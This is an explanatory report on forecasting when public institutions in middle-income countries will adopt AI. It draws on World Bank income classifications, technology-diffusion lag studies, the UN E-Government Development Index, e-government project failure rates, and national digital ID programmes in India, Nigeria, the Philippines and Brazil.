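# Forecasting how fast AI will enter public institutions in middle-income countries

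## What is being forecast and how adoption is measured

Public institutions are the bodies through which a state exercises its powers, such as ministries, tax authorities, courts, welfare agencies and public hospitals. They have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), at very different speeds in different countries. A forecast for middle-income countries estimates when their institutions will adopt AI and how deep the use will go by each date. The forecaster first has to define which countries count as middle-income, which kind of AI is meant, and what an institution must do to count as a user. The definition of a user alone can move the forecast date by years.

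### The countries

"Middle-income" is a category of the World Bank, the international institution that lends to governments for development. On 1 July each year the Bank sorts the world's economies into four groups by gross national income per person in the previous year, that is, everything a country's residents earn, at home and abroad, divided by the population. It converts the result into US dollars at an exchange rate averaged over three years, which damps currency swings. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds in force since July 2026:

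| Group | Income per person in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Low income | $1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle income | $1,176 to $4,635 |
| Upper-middle income | $4,636 to $14,375 |
| High income | more than $14,375 |

A middle-income country is one in either of the two middle rows. *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026) lists 47 lower-middle-income economies, among them India, Nigeria, Kenya, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The upper-middle group has 59, if one adds July's five arrivals to the World Bank's list for the year before; Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Indonesia and China are all there. Most of the world's people live in one group or the other, according to Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*

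Incomes vary widely among middle-income countries. Nigeria, at about $1,250 per person according to Financial Nigeria's *Nigeria retains lower-middle income status in World Bank global income update* (2026), is just above the group's lower limit. China, at $14,230, is $145 below the upper limit and has more than eleven times Nigeria's income per person. Regions within a country can also fall into different income groups. India's average is $2,760, but the Free Press Journal reports $6,217 for Delhi and $984 for the state of Bihar, which would count as low-income if it were a country. A statement about India's tax offices or courts therefore averages over very different places.

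The thresholds also do not mark any real break between countries. The World Bank set the lowest one in the 1980s to decide which countries could get cheap loans, and Our World in Data notes that living standards do not jump at any of them. A country can cross a threshold just because its statistics were revised. The Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Jordan rose to upper-middle income largely because its statistical office recalculated the economy and found it nearly 10% larger. Togo left the low-income group because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%. Viet Nam did move up through growth, with income per person rising from $4,490 to $4,970 in a year according to VnEconomy's *Vietnam officially elevated to upper-middle income status* (2026). But it had missed the threshold by only a few dollars in 2024, and its ministries are unlikely to have become fundamentally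 different in between.

If China left the middle-income group, every total for the group would change. *High-income status seen around corner* (Zhou and Ouyang, 2026) quotes the economist Sun Xuegong, who expects China to become a high-income country within one to two years. The average for middle-income countries could then fall even if no institution had stopped using an AI system. A forecast can avoid this by using a fixed list of countries, as Our World in Data does in its charts by applying the latest classification to all years. A forecast made now would include China, which was upper-middle-income in July 2026, even if its classification changes in July 2027.

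The World Bank classifies countries by income alone and leaves out the quality of public services. People's Daily's *The 'developed country' label is actually a trap* (2026) makes this point while objecting to anyone calling China developed. The newspaper has an obvious political interest in the matter, but the point is correct. Income is a proxy for what a government can do with new software, and two countries at $5,000 per person may have very different tax administrations.

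### The kinds of AI

Governments used AI long before chatbots. Predictive AI learns from past records to score or classify new cases, for example to flag tax returns that are probably false or rivers that will probably flood. In Brazil, models trained on municipal audit data estimate which local governments have a higher risk of corruption, and federal auditors use the estimates to choose where to look. Generative AI produces text, images, speech or code, usually in answer to a typed request. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time and the agents developers build on them.

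The leading models of late 2026 can summarise long documents, translate, draft letters and write working software. They have outscored most human experts on tests of advanced mathematics and science for some time. An agent also plans and carries out a series of steps, searching the web or operating other programs as it goes. An agent in a tax office could open a case file, look up the relevant rule, work out what the taxpayer owes and draft the letter.

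These categories overlap. A small language model running on a ministry's own server is generative but probably far from the frontier. The frontier also moves, so a court that adopts a leading model this year and still runs it in 2030 will no longer be using frontier AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds from tender records that most of the AI that governments in poorer countries buy is predictive. Anyone who counts those systems will conclude that AI arrived years ago. This report forecasts when newer, more general AI will follow. The older systems are evidence about that only to the extent that both kinds involve the same offices, data and lawyers.

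### Five stages of adoption

The word "adopted" is vague because adoption happens in steps. The World Bank describes an organisation gathering information, selecting a product, piloting it, evaluating the pilot and implementing the system, with each step taking scarce time and money. These steps follow the organisation's decisions, but for measurement it is more useful to divide adoption into five stages based on what an outsider could check.

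| Stage | What has to be true | Where evidence turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials can open the tool at work | Licence counts, staff surveys |
| Pilot | One office tries it on one task for a limited time | Project reports, press releases |
| Contract | The institution has committed money to continuing use | Tender and award notices |
| Routine use | Most officials who do the task use it in an ordinary week | Usage logs, official returns |
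| Role in decisions | Its output affects what the state does to a particular person or firm | Regulations, audits, court cases |

Access can be unofficial. In shadow AI, staff use a tool without their employer's permission or knowledge, typically on their own phones, so an institution can be at the access stage without its director knowing. The contract stage carries a risk of vendor lock-in, where the buyer cannot change supplier without losing data or rebuilding its systems.

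Adoption usually follows the order in the table, with some exceptions. A ministry whose own programmers build a tool on a free model may never sign a contract. A risk score can shape thousands of audits even if only a dozen analysts consult it. A drafting assistant may be on every desk for a decade without affecting a decision. The last stage has the largest consequences for citizens, good or bad, and a government may have sound reasons to stop before it, so it should not be treated as the goal.

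### One tax office, two honest forecasts

In 2026, a hypothetical tax authority in an upper-middle-income country lets its staff use the chat assistant bundled with their office software. In 2027, forty officials spend six months testing a system that summarises taxpayers' objections and drafts replies. The test goes well, but the first tender collapses after a losing bidder complains, and the authority signs a contract in 2029. Training, a new form and a change to the case database take two more years, so most of the officials who handle objections don't use the system in an ordinary week until 2031. In 2034, the authority starts using the system's assessment to decide which objections a senior officer reads and which get a standard refusal.

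Now suppose that in 2025 two forecasters had each had to say when this authority would adopt frontier AI. One has access in mind and answers 2026. The other has routine use in mind and answers 2031. Both are exactly right. They differ by five years, and they agree about the technology, the country and the office. A third, who cares about citizens' rights and so about decisions, would say 2034. (If the authority has scored tax returns with predictive AI since 2019, a fourth could say that the question is out of date.)

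Surveys have the same problem. If this authority were surveyed in 2028 about whether it "uses AI", the answer would be yes if stage one counts as use and no if only stage four does, so the result would depend on who fills in the form and how they interpret the term. A usable forecast specifies the stage, and preferably the task as well.

A forecast must also specify whether it counts countries or people. Counting countries gives Kiribati the same weight as India, while counting people makes the result depend heavily on India and China. Either is reasonable to forecast, but adoption could reach half of middle-income countries years before or after it reaches half of their people.

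### Lag, intensity and the two ends of government

An adoption lag is the number of years between one country or group reaching a given level of adoption and another reaching the same level. The World Bank puts the lag between high-income and lower-income countries at about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. For ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, the lag was measured in months. More than 70% of traffic came from the United States at launch, and within six months middle-income countries accounted for half of it.

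Middle-income countries have most of the world's population, so half of the traffic is less than their share. Intensity of use, meaning how much people use a technology once it has arrived, was far more unequal than access. By April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, against 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income ones and 0.7% in low-income ones. These percentages count users, not how often each of them uses ChatGPT. Because access spreads quickly but deep use develops slowly, a lag measured at access will be much shorter than one measured at routine use.

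People who hope for a short lag often appeal to leapfrogging, the adoption of a new technology without first passing through the older ones that rich countries used. Whether that can happen depends a good deal on the part of government. The front end deals with citizens directly, for example through a help line, a classroom or a clinic. The back end handles internal administration, such as allocating cases, checking payments and forecasting revenue. Some leapfrogging is possible in the front end, because a taxpayer with a basic phone can ask a voice assistant a question without ever having used a website.

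The back end has less AI. Back-end AI needs records, which are usually kept in a management information system, the database software an agency uses to track its cases, payments or staff. It also benefits from digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity, payments and data exchange that many agencies can build on. Where many records are on paper or known only to a clerk, someone has to digitize them first. In a 2026 World Bank survey, officials named data as the main obstacle at the back end, and skills and connectivity at the front end.

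The forecast therefore depends on the choice of reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can be used to forecast it. If frontier AI in a ministry resembles ChatGPT on a phone, past cases suggest adoption within months, but they suggest a much longer wait if it resembles the internet, a national identity scheme or the computerisation of a court system. There is no formula for choosing the right class, so forecasters can only ask what slowed or sped up the earlier cases and whether the same factors are present now.

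### Why the state may keep its own pace

Firms and individuals in middle-income countries have adopted AI quickly. In World Bank surveys across India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of small firms on average had adopted AI chatbots in their operations, compared with a quarter in the United States. Four differences make it hard to forecast adoption by the state from that figure.

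A small firm can buy an AI subscription in an afternoon, but a public agency generally has to write and publish a specification, wait for bids, score them and get through any appeal. By then, the product in the specification may be two generations old. Agencies also know little about what they are buying. The World Bank observes that some governments delay a purchase until better evidence arrives, while others go ahead and end up with systems that do not work or do not fit their needs.

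Many legal systems also require an authority to give reasons when it refuses a benefit or raises a tax bill, and let the citizen challenge those reasons in court. A company that ranks its customers with a model seldom owes them such an explanation. This duty greatly constrains the use of AI to decide claims, but has little effect on an official who uses a chatbot to edit a memo.

A shop that ignores a useful tool may lose business to a competitor, but a tax office has no competitors and goes on collecting taxes even when it is slow. The pressure to adopt has to come from another source, such as a minister, a budget crisis, a lender or an embarrassing backlog.

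Citizens cannot opt out of a public agency's AI the way a customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can change banks. A family that a welfare agency has wrongly scored as too well-off has nowhere else to apply. The World Bank reports that in Bangladesh, an AI method using mobile phone data identified poor households less accurately than the traditional way of targeting cash transfers. Such errors fall on the people least able to contest them, and a government that expects protests or lawsuits has reason to adopt AI slowly.

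Some of these features can also speed up adoption. A state monopoly can impose a change everywhere at once. A single order can require every taxpayer to file electronically, a power no private firm has over its customers. Public administration also has more work that generative AI could do or assist with than other sectors, particularly in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Tax authorities have been among the more enthusiastic users in government. The case for expecting slow adoption is therefore weaker for an institution with good records, a determined minister and a task where mistakes are easy to correct.

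The obstacles also affect different stages of adoption. Tender rules do not stop a clerk from opening a chatbot on a phone, so officials may be hardly behind everyone else in access to AI, counting shadow AI. Procurement delays the contract, the absence of competitors removes much of the pressure to use AI routinely, and the duty to give reasons is most restrictive once a system has a role in decisions. The state should therefore fall further behind the rest of society at each stage, and a forecast based on the speed of consumer adoption will be wrong mainly about the later stages.

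## Cross-country statistics on how earlier technologies and e-government spread

Frontier AI is too new to have a long record in government, but older technologies have one. Economists have estimated how many years the telephone, the tractor and the internet took to reach different countries, and the United Nations (UN) has scored governments' online services since the early 2000s. If governments get access to AI early but use it routinely only much later, a similar delay should appear in how these older technologies spread.

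### How to date an arrival

Statistics on a technology usually start when its use is already growing, so for most technologies there is no record of the year a given country first used them. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) inferred that year from the shape of the growth curve. They covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

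Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mechanised spindle of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. They plot how much of a technology each country uses relative to the size of its economy. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, steep at first and then flatter, but their positions differ. A curve further to the right means that the country got the technology later, so the horizontal shift gives the lag. The vertical shift gives the intensity of use, since a country with a lower curve uses less of the technology however long one waits.

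In simplified form, the equation they fit is:

ln(use) = ln(GDP) + a + b·t + c·[0.3·ln(t − T − D) − 0.7·ln(GDP per person)]

plus a trend that groups of countries share. Here t is the current year, T is the year of invention and D is the number of years the country took to adopt. The constant a is specific to one country and one technology, and the intensity of use comes from it. The constants b and c belong to the technology and are the same in every country.

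The lag enters only through the logarithm of t − T − D, the number of years since the technology arrived. A logarithm rises quickly at first and then slows. With the average value that Comin and Mestieri use for c, moving from five to six years after arrival raises use by about 28%, other things equal, while moving from 50 to 51 years raises it by less than 3%. A country where tractor use is still leaping ahead every year therefore probably got its first tractors recently, even if its statistics start late. (D counts from the invention. The adoption lag between two countries, as defined in the previous section, is the difference between their values of D.)

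The method needs data from the steep part of the curve, and often there are none. Comin and Mestieri started with 1,841 pairs of a country and a technology and kept the 1,189 whose estimated dates were both plausible and reasonably precise. The average lag over those pairs was 42 years. Some of their averages are:

| Technology | Invented | Average years to adoption | Intensity of use (Western average = 100) |
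|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

The intensity figures are model parameters that already account for each country's income, so a 47 for the internet doesn't mean the average country has 47 users for every 100 in a rich one.

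### Faster arrival, wider gaps in use

New technologies have reached countries sooner over time, and the lag has shrunk faster outside the West. Comin and Mestieri compare 17 rich countries that the economic historian Angus Maddison classed as Western, including Japan, with all other countries. On their fitted trend, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 to reach a non-Western one. The figures are about 20 and 34 years for a technology from 1900, and about 11 and 14 for one from 1983. The gap between the two groups fell from about 42 years to three. Comin (2016) also notes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and developing countries within a very few years of each other.

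By contrast, the gap in intensity of use between Western and non-Western countries widened. The trend puts non-Western countries at about 55% of the Western level for a technology dating from 1820 and about 24% for one from 1983. When Comin and Mestieri put the trends in arrival time and intensity of use into a growth model, it reproduced about three-quarters of the widening in the income gap between the two groups from 1820 to 2000. They attribute much of the nineteenth-century divergence to late arrival and the twentieth-century divergence to less intensive use.

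Both trends hold up under a good deal of checking. The method assumes that every country's curve bends in the same way. When Comin and Mestieri let the shape vary, they could not reject that assumption for 94% of the pairs. Across their alternative versions, the yearly decline in intensity ranged from 0.37% to 0.89%. But a steady decline does not match the table neatly, because the internet has a higher intensity than the car. Comin and Mestieri mention a single drop around 1860 as another reading, although a steady decline fits their data somewhat better.

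Newer evidence on digital technologies is more encouraging. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital and renewable-energy ones. They found that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Average intensity of use in developing economies was 53% of the level in advanced ones. This gap widened for older technologies but was starting to narrow for the post-2000 ones. The narrowing is the most relevant result for AI, which is also recent and digital, but it is also the least certain. A technology from 2005 has been in use for only two decades, so it is hard to tell where its use will level off, and a gap can narrow for a while because latecomers are still in the fast-growing phase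 of adoption.

Studies define a technology's arrival differently. Comin and Mestieri find an average of six years for the internet, but across only 42 countries, while the World Bank gives 20 years for it to reach lower-income countries. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* measures the time from invention to first use in a country, which can mean one person in the capital with a laptop. On that measure, the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while the newest digital technologies take days. Only the longer figures have much bearing on when a tax office will use a system every week.

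It is hard to judge how far these results apply to governments. In much of the world, governments ran the railways, the post and the telegraph, and the average country's intensity on those is fairly high, between 63% and 73% of the Western level. This is weak evidence that states are good at spreading technologies they choose to adopt, because many governments also ran the telephone network, where the figure is 34%. The state-run networks are also mostly older than the other technologies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ownership from that of age.

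The order in which countries adopt technologies is more stable than the speed at which they adopt them. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries ranked very similarly from one technology to the next, and that adoption levels differed across countries about five times as much as incomes did. A country's record with telephones and computers is therefore a decent guide to where it will rank in adopting AI. They also found that the gap in any one technology closed at about 4% a year, which would halve it in roughly 17 years, and that it closed three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. This is consistent with the widening gap that Comin and Mestieri found, because they compared new technologies with old ones. Comin has since written a background paper for the World Bank's 2026 report with Xavier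 Cirera, Marcio Cruz and Kyungmin Lee, which draws lessons for AI from how developing countries adopted other advanced digital technologies.

### Ten years behind on the UN's index

The UN's E-Government Development Index is closer to the subject. The UN has published it every two years since 2008, and less regularly before that. It runs from 0 to 1 and averages three components: online services, telecommunications infrastructure, and human capital, which mostly means education. The UN's *E-Government Survey 2024 Technical Appendix* (2024) explains how the online-services score works. Volunteers answer 183 questions about each country's national portal and main ministry websites. Most features earn one point if they are present. Transactions such as applying for a licence can earn two if the citizen can finish everything online, including payment. Services carry 45% of the weight and tools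 for public participation 35%. The UN then rescales the totals so that the best country gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

Scores rise steeply with income. Figures in the United Nations' *Global Trends in E-Government* (2024) give these averages for 2024, with the overall score worked out from the three components:

| Income group | Online services | Telecoms | Human capital | Overall | Countries above the world average |
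|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 57 of 60 |
| Upper-middle | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 31 of 52 |
| Lower-middle | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 17 of 55 |
| Low | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0 of 26 |

Counting the countries that have passed a given score gives a rough estimate, in years, of the lag between income groups. In 2016, 29 countries scored above 0.75, the UN's threshold for a "very high" score. By 2026, 84 did, according to Shang (2026), in Xinhua's Chinese-language *UN Survey*. If scores followed income exactly, the median high-income country would rank about 30th in the world and the median upper-middle-income country about 86th. The high-income country would then have passed 0.75 around 2016, and the upper-middle-income country about ten years later.

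The lower threshold of 0.50 gives the same lag between upper-middle-income and lower-middle-income countries. In 2014, 87 countries were above it, and the median upper-middle-income country would rank about 87th. In 2024, 138 countries were above it, and the median lower-middle-income country would rank about 140th. So on this index, each income group seems to follow the one above it by about a decade.

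This estimate is probably somewhat too long. Scores do not follow income exactly: South Africa scored 0.8616 in 2024, above the average for rich countries, while three rich countries were below the world average. This overlap brings the typical members of the groups closer together. Rescaling also tends to lengthen the estimate. The UN warns that its online-services values are relative to other countries at the time, so if the leaders keep improving, a score of 0.75 in 2026 takes better services than it did in 2016. On the other hand, the UN changed the definitions of the other two components in 2024, and one of those changes may have helped poorer countries.

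Projecting from recent growth gives much less stable answers. Upper-middle-income countries gained about 0.03 on the overall index between 2022 and 2024. At that pace they would need about 11 years to reach the level that rich countries had in 2024, which agrees well with the count of countries. But nearly all of the gain came from telecommunications. Their online-services score rose by only 1.6% in two years, and at that pace they would need about 41 years to reach the rich countries' 2024 score. Lower-middle-income countries, whose services score rose by 8.6%, would need about 14 years. The poorer group is unlikely to get there 27 years sooner, and two years of data from a relative index cannot support a projection that long. Still, infrastructure seems to have been spreading faster than the services that are supposed to run on it.

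Some middle-income governments offer much better online services than their countries' income would suggest. Five countries that the UN counted as lower-middle-income in 2024 scored higher for online services than the average rich country: Ukraine (0.9854), Mongolia (0.8222), India (0.8184), the Philippines (0.8054) and Kenya (0.7770). Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) lists Kazakhstan among the newcomers to the top class of the UN's 2026 survey, which in 2024 contained only high-income countries. Kazakhstan was upper-middle-income at that time. This is reasonable evidence that middle-income countries can leapfrog richer ones, at least in what their governments put on their websites.

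### One large country crossing a line

The United Nations (2024) reported in its summary of the 2024 survey that the share of the world's population lagging in digital government fell from 45.0% in 2022 to 22.4% in 2024. If half of the lagging population really caught up in two years, assuming a ten-year lag would be far too pessimistic.

The UN counts people as lagging in e-government if their country scores below the world average, so the share who lag can change only when a country crosses the average or when populations grow at different rates. India scored 0.5883 in 2022, just under that year's average of 0.6102, and 0.6678 in 2024, just over the new average of 0.6382. India has about 18% of the world's people, so its crossing accounts for about 18 points, or four-fifths, of the 22.6-point fall in the share. If India had improved a little less, the UN would have announced a drop from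 45% to about 40%.

India's improvement was real and partly due to years of investment in shared systems such as Aadhaar, the national digital identity. But the UN also changed its infrastructure component in 2024, dropping fixed broadband subscriptions and adding affordability. India has few fixed lines per person and some of the world's cheapest mobile data, so the change probably raised its score. The average infrastructure score for all lower-middle-income countries rose by 33.7% in the same two years, which would be very fast if the rise came only from new cables and masts.

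Xinhua reports that by 2026 the average index had risen by another 4.6%, but the number of people living in countries below the average had stopped falling. It was 1.95 billion, 53.3 million more than in 2024. The threshold rises with the average, and ordinary population growth in those countries would produce an increase at least that large, so the increase does not reflect a reversal. The date on which a country passes a fixed score is therefore much more useful for forecasting than the number of people below a moving average.

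### What a good website does not prove

Two-thirds of the UN's index, the telecommunications and human capital components, mainly describes a country's phones and schools, which matter for e-government but would be there without it. Since 2024, however, the UN has scored one of the five parts of human capital, e-government literacy, from features of government portals. The remaining third measures government directly, but only the services it offers, not how much people use them. A volunteer who finds an online form for registering a business gives the same mark whether ten thousand firms used it last year or nobody did. In terms of the five stages, a point on the index is rough evidence of the contract stage, since somebody must have paid for the form, but not of routine use.

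Uganda shows how far a country's online services can get ahead of its infrastructure. In 2024, this low-income country scored 0.6069 for online services, above the average for upper-middle-income countries, but only 0.2299 for infrastructure. Many of the intended users presumably could not reach the services. A similar gap could open with AI assistants, which a ministry can launch in a few weeks and announce as a national service.

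The volunteers also look at the government from the outside, so the index covers the front end and almost none of the back end. A country with a polished portal may have clerks who print out each application and retype it into another system. (Some low scores have the opposite problem. The UN admits that it could not fully assess a few countries, Afghanistan and Yemen among them, and that this contributed to their falls in 2024.)

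The World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index covers governments' internal systems, such as those for budgets and payroll, along with public services, citizen engagement and the laws and institutions behind them. The Bank has published it for 2020, 2022 and 2025. It sorts economies into four groups, from A at the top to D, without ranking them individually. The World Bank's *2025 GovTech Maturity Index* (2025) finds uneven progress since 2022 and a growing gap between groups A and D. At the launch, Delfina Soares, director of UNU-EGOV, the United Nations University's digital governance unit, said citizen engagement was still the weakest area despite steady progress since 2020.

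A weakness of the GovTech index is that governments largely grade themselves. For 2025, officials in 158 economies answered the questions, and the Bank used public information for 39 others. Bank staff gathered the information for the 2020 edition, and self-reporting began with the 2022 edition. When a country moves up a group between editions, its systems may have improved, or the answers may have come from an official who knew the systems better or was keener to make them look modern. Officials who report a working payroll system also don't have to prove that every ministry uses it. The index is useful for checking whether a given system exists in a given country, but much less useful for estimating a lag in years.

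The two indices also differ on the poorest countries. On the GovTech index, the bottom group has fallen further behind since 2022, while in the 2026 UN survey the least developed countries raised their average score by 16% in two years. Differences in method could easily explain the disagreement. Neither result changes the estimate much for middle-income countries, which are mostly between the extremes.

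### Projects that failed and projects that took years

Indices record the systems that exist and leave out the ones that governments started and gave up. The best-known estimate of how often projects fail comes from *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003) by Richard Heeks, a University of Manchester researcher who studies information systems in developing countries. He estimated that 35% of projects were total failures, meaning that the government never got the system running or abandoned it straight away. Another 50% were partial failures, which missed major goals or had serious unwanted effects, and 15% were successes.

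People have quoted these percentages for more than twenty years, usually with more confidence than they deserve. Heeks offered them as a working estimate, based on earlier studies and a few dozen case reports rather than a random sample of projects. Researchers like to write up disasters and agencies like to publicise successes, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The "partial failure" category is also very broad. If a ministry promises that every firm will file its taxes online and 60% of them do, Heeks's definition counts that as a partial failure, although most finance ministers would be very pleased with the result. The estimate supports the claim that failure was common around 2000, but not a claim that 85% of AI projects will fail.

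*Financial Management Information Systems* (2011), by Cem Dener, Joanna Watkins and William Dorotinsky, reviews 25 years of World Bank projects on the systems that treasuries use to record budgets, payments and accounts. It covers 87 projects in 51 countries, and 55 of the projects were complete. A project generally took at least six or seven years, and delays were common. Most of the completed projects left the finance ministry with a system that it used at least in part.

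That is a much better record than the one Heeks reported, partly because the two reviews counted different things. The World Bank was reviewing its own loans, which had already passed an appraisal and came with staff assigned to see them through. Heeks's population would include a town council's abandoned website, but the Bank's would not. The Bank's reviewers also treated a system in operation as a good result, a lower bar than meeting every major goal. Treasury systems may also be easier to introduce than most, because a finance ministry can refuse to pay any agency that will not use them.

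Combining the two sources gives a crude estimate of the wait for a working system. If each attempt takes six and a half years and 35% of attempts end with no system in use, the average wait is about ten years. The actual wait would be shorter because governments tend to drop hopeless projects before the end, but longer where they delay several years before trying again.

These durations matter most for back-office uses of AI, which need digital case records. Many middle-income treasuries already have a management information system, but a welfare agency or land registry that still works on paper would face the six or seven years that such projects have taken. AI that writes software should shorten the programming, but past projects also required ministries to run tenders, agree on common accounting codes, transfer old records and train thousands of staff. An agency that began such a project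 in 2027 and kept to the historical pace would have its first usable records in 2033 or 2034.

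## Case histories of national digital identity programmes

A digital identity programme gives each resident a number or an account that an office can check electronically. It is in important respects a close precedent for AI in government, because a state usually buys the system centrally, defends it in court, and then has to get its own agencies to use it. The programmes also publish counts of both holders and identity checks, so researchers can date their use as well as their introduction, which is hard to do with the UN's index of online services.

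| Programme | Decision | First enrolment | Half the adults | Nearly everyone | Routine use by agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Aadhaar | 2006 | 2010 | about 2013 | 2016 | 2017–18 |
| Brazil, gov.br account | 2019 | 2019 | by 2021 | about 2025 | by 2023 |
| Nigeria, National Identification Number | 2007 | 2012 | about 2022 | not yet | partial |
| Philippines, PhilSys | 2018 | 2020 | about 2021 | 2024 | beginning in 2026 |
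| Kenya, Huduma Namba, then Maisha Namba | 2018 | 2019, again in 2023 | not yet on the new card | not yet | not yet |

The dates by which half of adults had registered are estimates from registration totals, most of which include children. The sixth case, Indonesia's electronic identity card, is most useful for what it shows about corruption.

### How India enrolled a billion people

The Indian government approved a unique number for families below the poverty line in March 2006, according to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI). Committees spent almost three years on the design before the government created UIDAI in January 2009 to carry it out. The agency issued its first number in a village in Maharashtra on 29 September 2010, about four and a half years after the approval. It issued its billionth about five and a half years later, on 4 April 2016, when 93% of adults had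 one, according to Business Standard's *UIDAI generates a billion (100 crore) Aadhaars* (2016).

UIDAI did this with very few staff. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021) counts 243 officials across the agency's headquarters and eight regional offices in March 2021. UIDAI had its own budget and spent about ₹8.9 billion in 2020–21, or roughly ₹7 per number issued. It contracted out most of the work. State departments, banks and public companies acted as registrars, either enrolling people themselves or hiring private agencies to do it. In March 2021 there were 177 registrars and 436 agencies.

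Registrars earned money for each person they enrolled, and in December 2013 UIDAI was issuing about 1.1 million numbers a day. Since January 2019 it has paid registrars ₹100 for every enrolment that produces a valid number, after checking their claims against the list of numbers generated. This gives everyone in the chain a reason to look for unregistered people.

Payment per head rewarded quantity, probably at the expense of quality. An operator who failed four times to get a good fingerprint could force the software to accept a bad one, a rule that UIDAI defended as a way to leave fewer people out. Holders requested and paid for 73% of the 30.4 million biometric updates in 2018–19, which the auditor read as a sign of poor capture at the start. UIDAI had also cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, a tiny share of 1.2 billion, although the auditor doubted that the agency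 was catching them all.

### Making the number compulsory

Governments can also speed up enrolment by refusing services to people without a number. India gradually began to require Aadhaar for subsidised food, guaranteed wage work and tax records. But compulsion explains only part of the growth, because operators had signed up about half the adults before most offices asked for the number. UIDAI's *Unique Identification Authority of India issues 51 crore Aadhaar numbers* (2013) reported 510 million numbers in December 2013 and described enrolment as entirely voluntary. The central government was then paying benefits through the number under 28 schemes in 121 districts, and some people surely enrolled because they expected to need it later.

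Nigeria is better evidence that compulsion speeds up enrolment. Its identity commission was created by a 2007 law and started enrolling people in 2012. In December 2020 the government told phone companies to block SIM cards not linked to an identity number. The National Bureau of Statistics counts 27.1 million numbers issued in 2021 and 22.5 million in 2022. Business Journal's *NIMC Reports 122m NIN Enrolment as at July 2025* (2025) gives a total of 72.7 million for January 2022, which leaves about 46 million for the nine years before 2021. The commission therefore enrolled people more than five times as fast in 2021 as it had on average over those nine years. The increase cannot be credited entirely to the SIM rule, because a World Bank-funded identity project also began in 2020.

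Enrolment then slowed. Total enrolment was 137.4 million in July 2026, according to Ndagi's *NIMC Registers 137m Nigerians As Tinubu Orders Full NIN Enrolment*, and the commission had added about 15 million people in the previous year. Biometric Update's *Nigeria looks beyond enrollment as digital ID passes 130 million* puts the World Bank project at $430 million, including French and European co-funding. The project requires 180 million enrolments by the end of 2026. Meeting that target would have taken nearly eight million enrolments a month from July, six times the recent pace.

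Nigeria's total enrolment is uncertain. The European Union asylum agency's *Availability of state support mechanism for individuals without social network* cites the statistics bureau's figure that about 40% of Nigerians held an identity number or card in August 2024. A year later, the identity commission counted more than half the population. Enrolment growth explains part of the difference, and some of the rest might come from people who have died or emigrated but remain in the database. A forecaster who relied on the commission's count alone would probably date each milestone too early.

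### Cards, printers and kickbacks

The Philippines registered people for its national ID faster than it could print their cards. UNESCAP's *90M Filipinos Now Registered in the National ID System* (2024) reports that 90 million people had registered by September 2024, or 97.8% of the target. Each was due a plastic card, which the Philippine Statistics Authority produced with the central bank and sent by post. The authority's *Over 10 million Filipinos receive their PhilIDs nationwide* (2022) reports that delivering the first 10.5 million cards took until April 2022, a year and a half after registration opened, and that these made up a third of that year's target.

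In October 2022 the authority began issuing a paper version, and it issued 10 million in 60 days, according to Biometric Update's *Philippines reaches 10M digital IDs issued in first 2 months*. Delivery of the plastic cards continued to lag, reaching 50 million by April 2024 and about 55 million by March 2026, while 90 million digital versions were ready to use, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Over 55M national ID cards delivered* (2026). Senators complained about the cards, although the software and the paper version already did most of what the card was meant to do.

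Brazil has a similar split between its online login and its physical identity card. The federal portal, gov.br, gives citizens one login for public services. Serpro, a state-owned technology company, reports in *Gov.br alcança a marca de 100 milhões de usuários cadastrados* that the portal launched in August 2019 and that two million people used government services digitally before then. The portal had 100 million accounts in 2021 and 166 million in 2025. The new national identity card, which holders have to collect, had reached just over 44 million people by January 2026.

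In Brazil, gov.br's *Relatório de monitoramento da estratégia 1T 2026* (2026) reports 283 million electronic signatures by the end of March, already above the government's December target of 240 million. But only 161 of the 950 planned service desks were open.

Brazil could move this fast because it hardly had to enrol anyone in person. Citizens can open a basic account online, then raise its security level by logging in through a bank or letting the app compare a photograph of their face with the driving-licence or electoral database. Other agencies had spent years building those records, and Brazil's row in the table leaves out that time. The pandemic, which closed many public offices soon after the launch, probably also helped.

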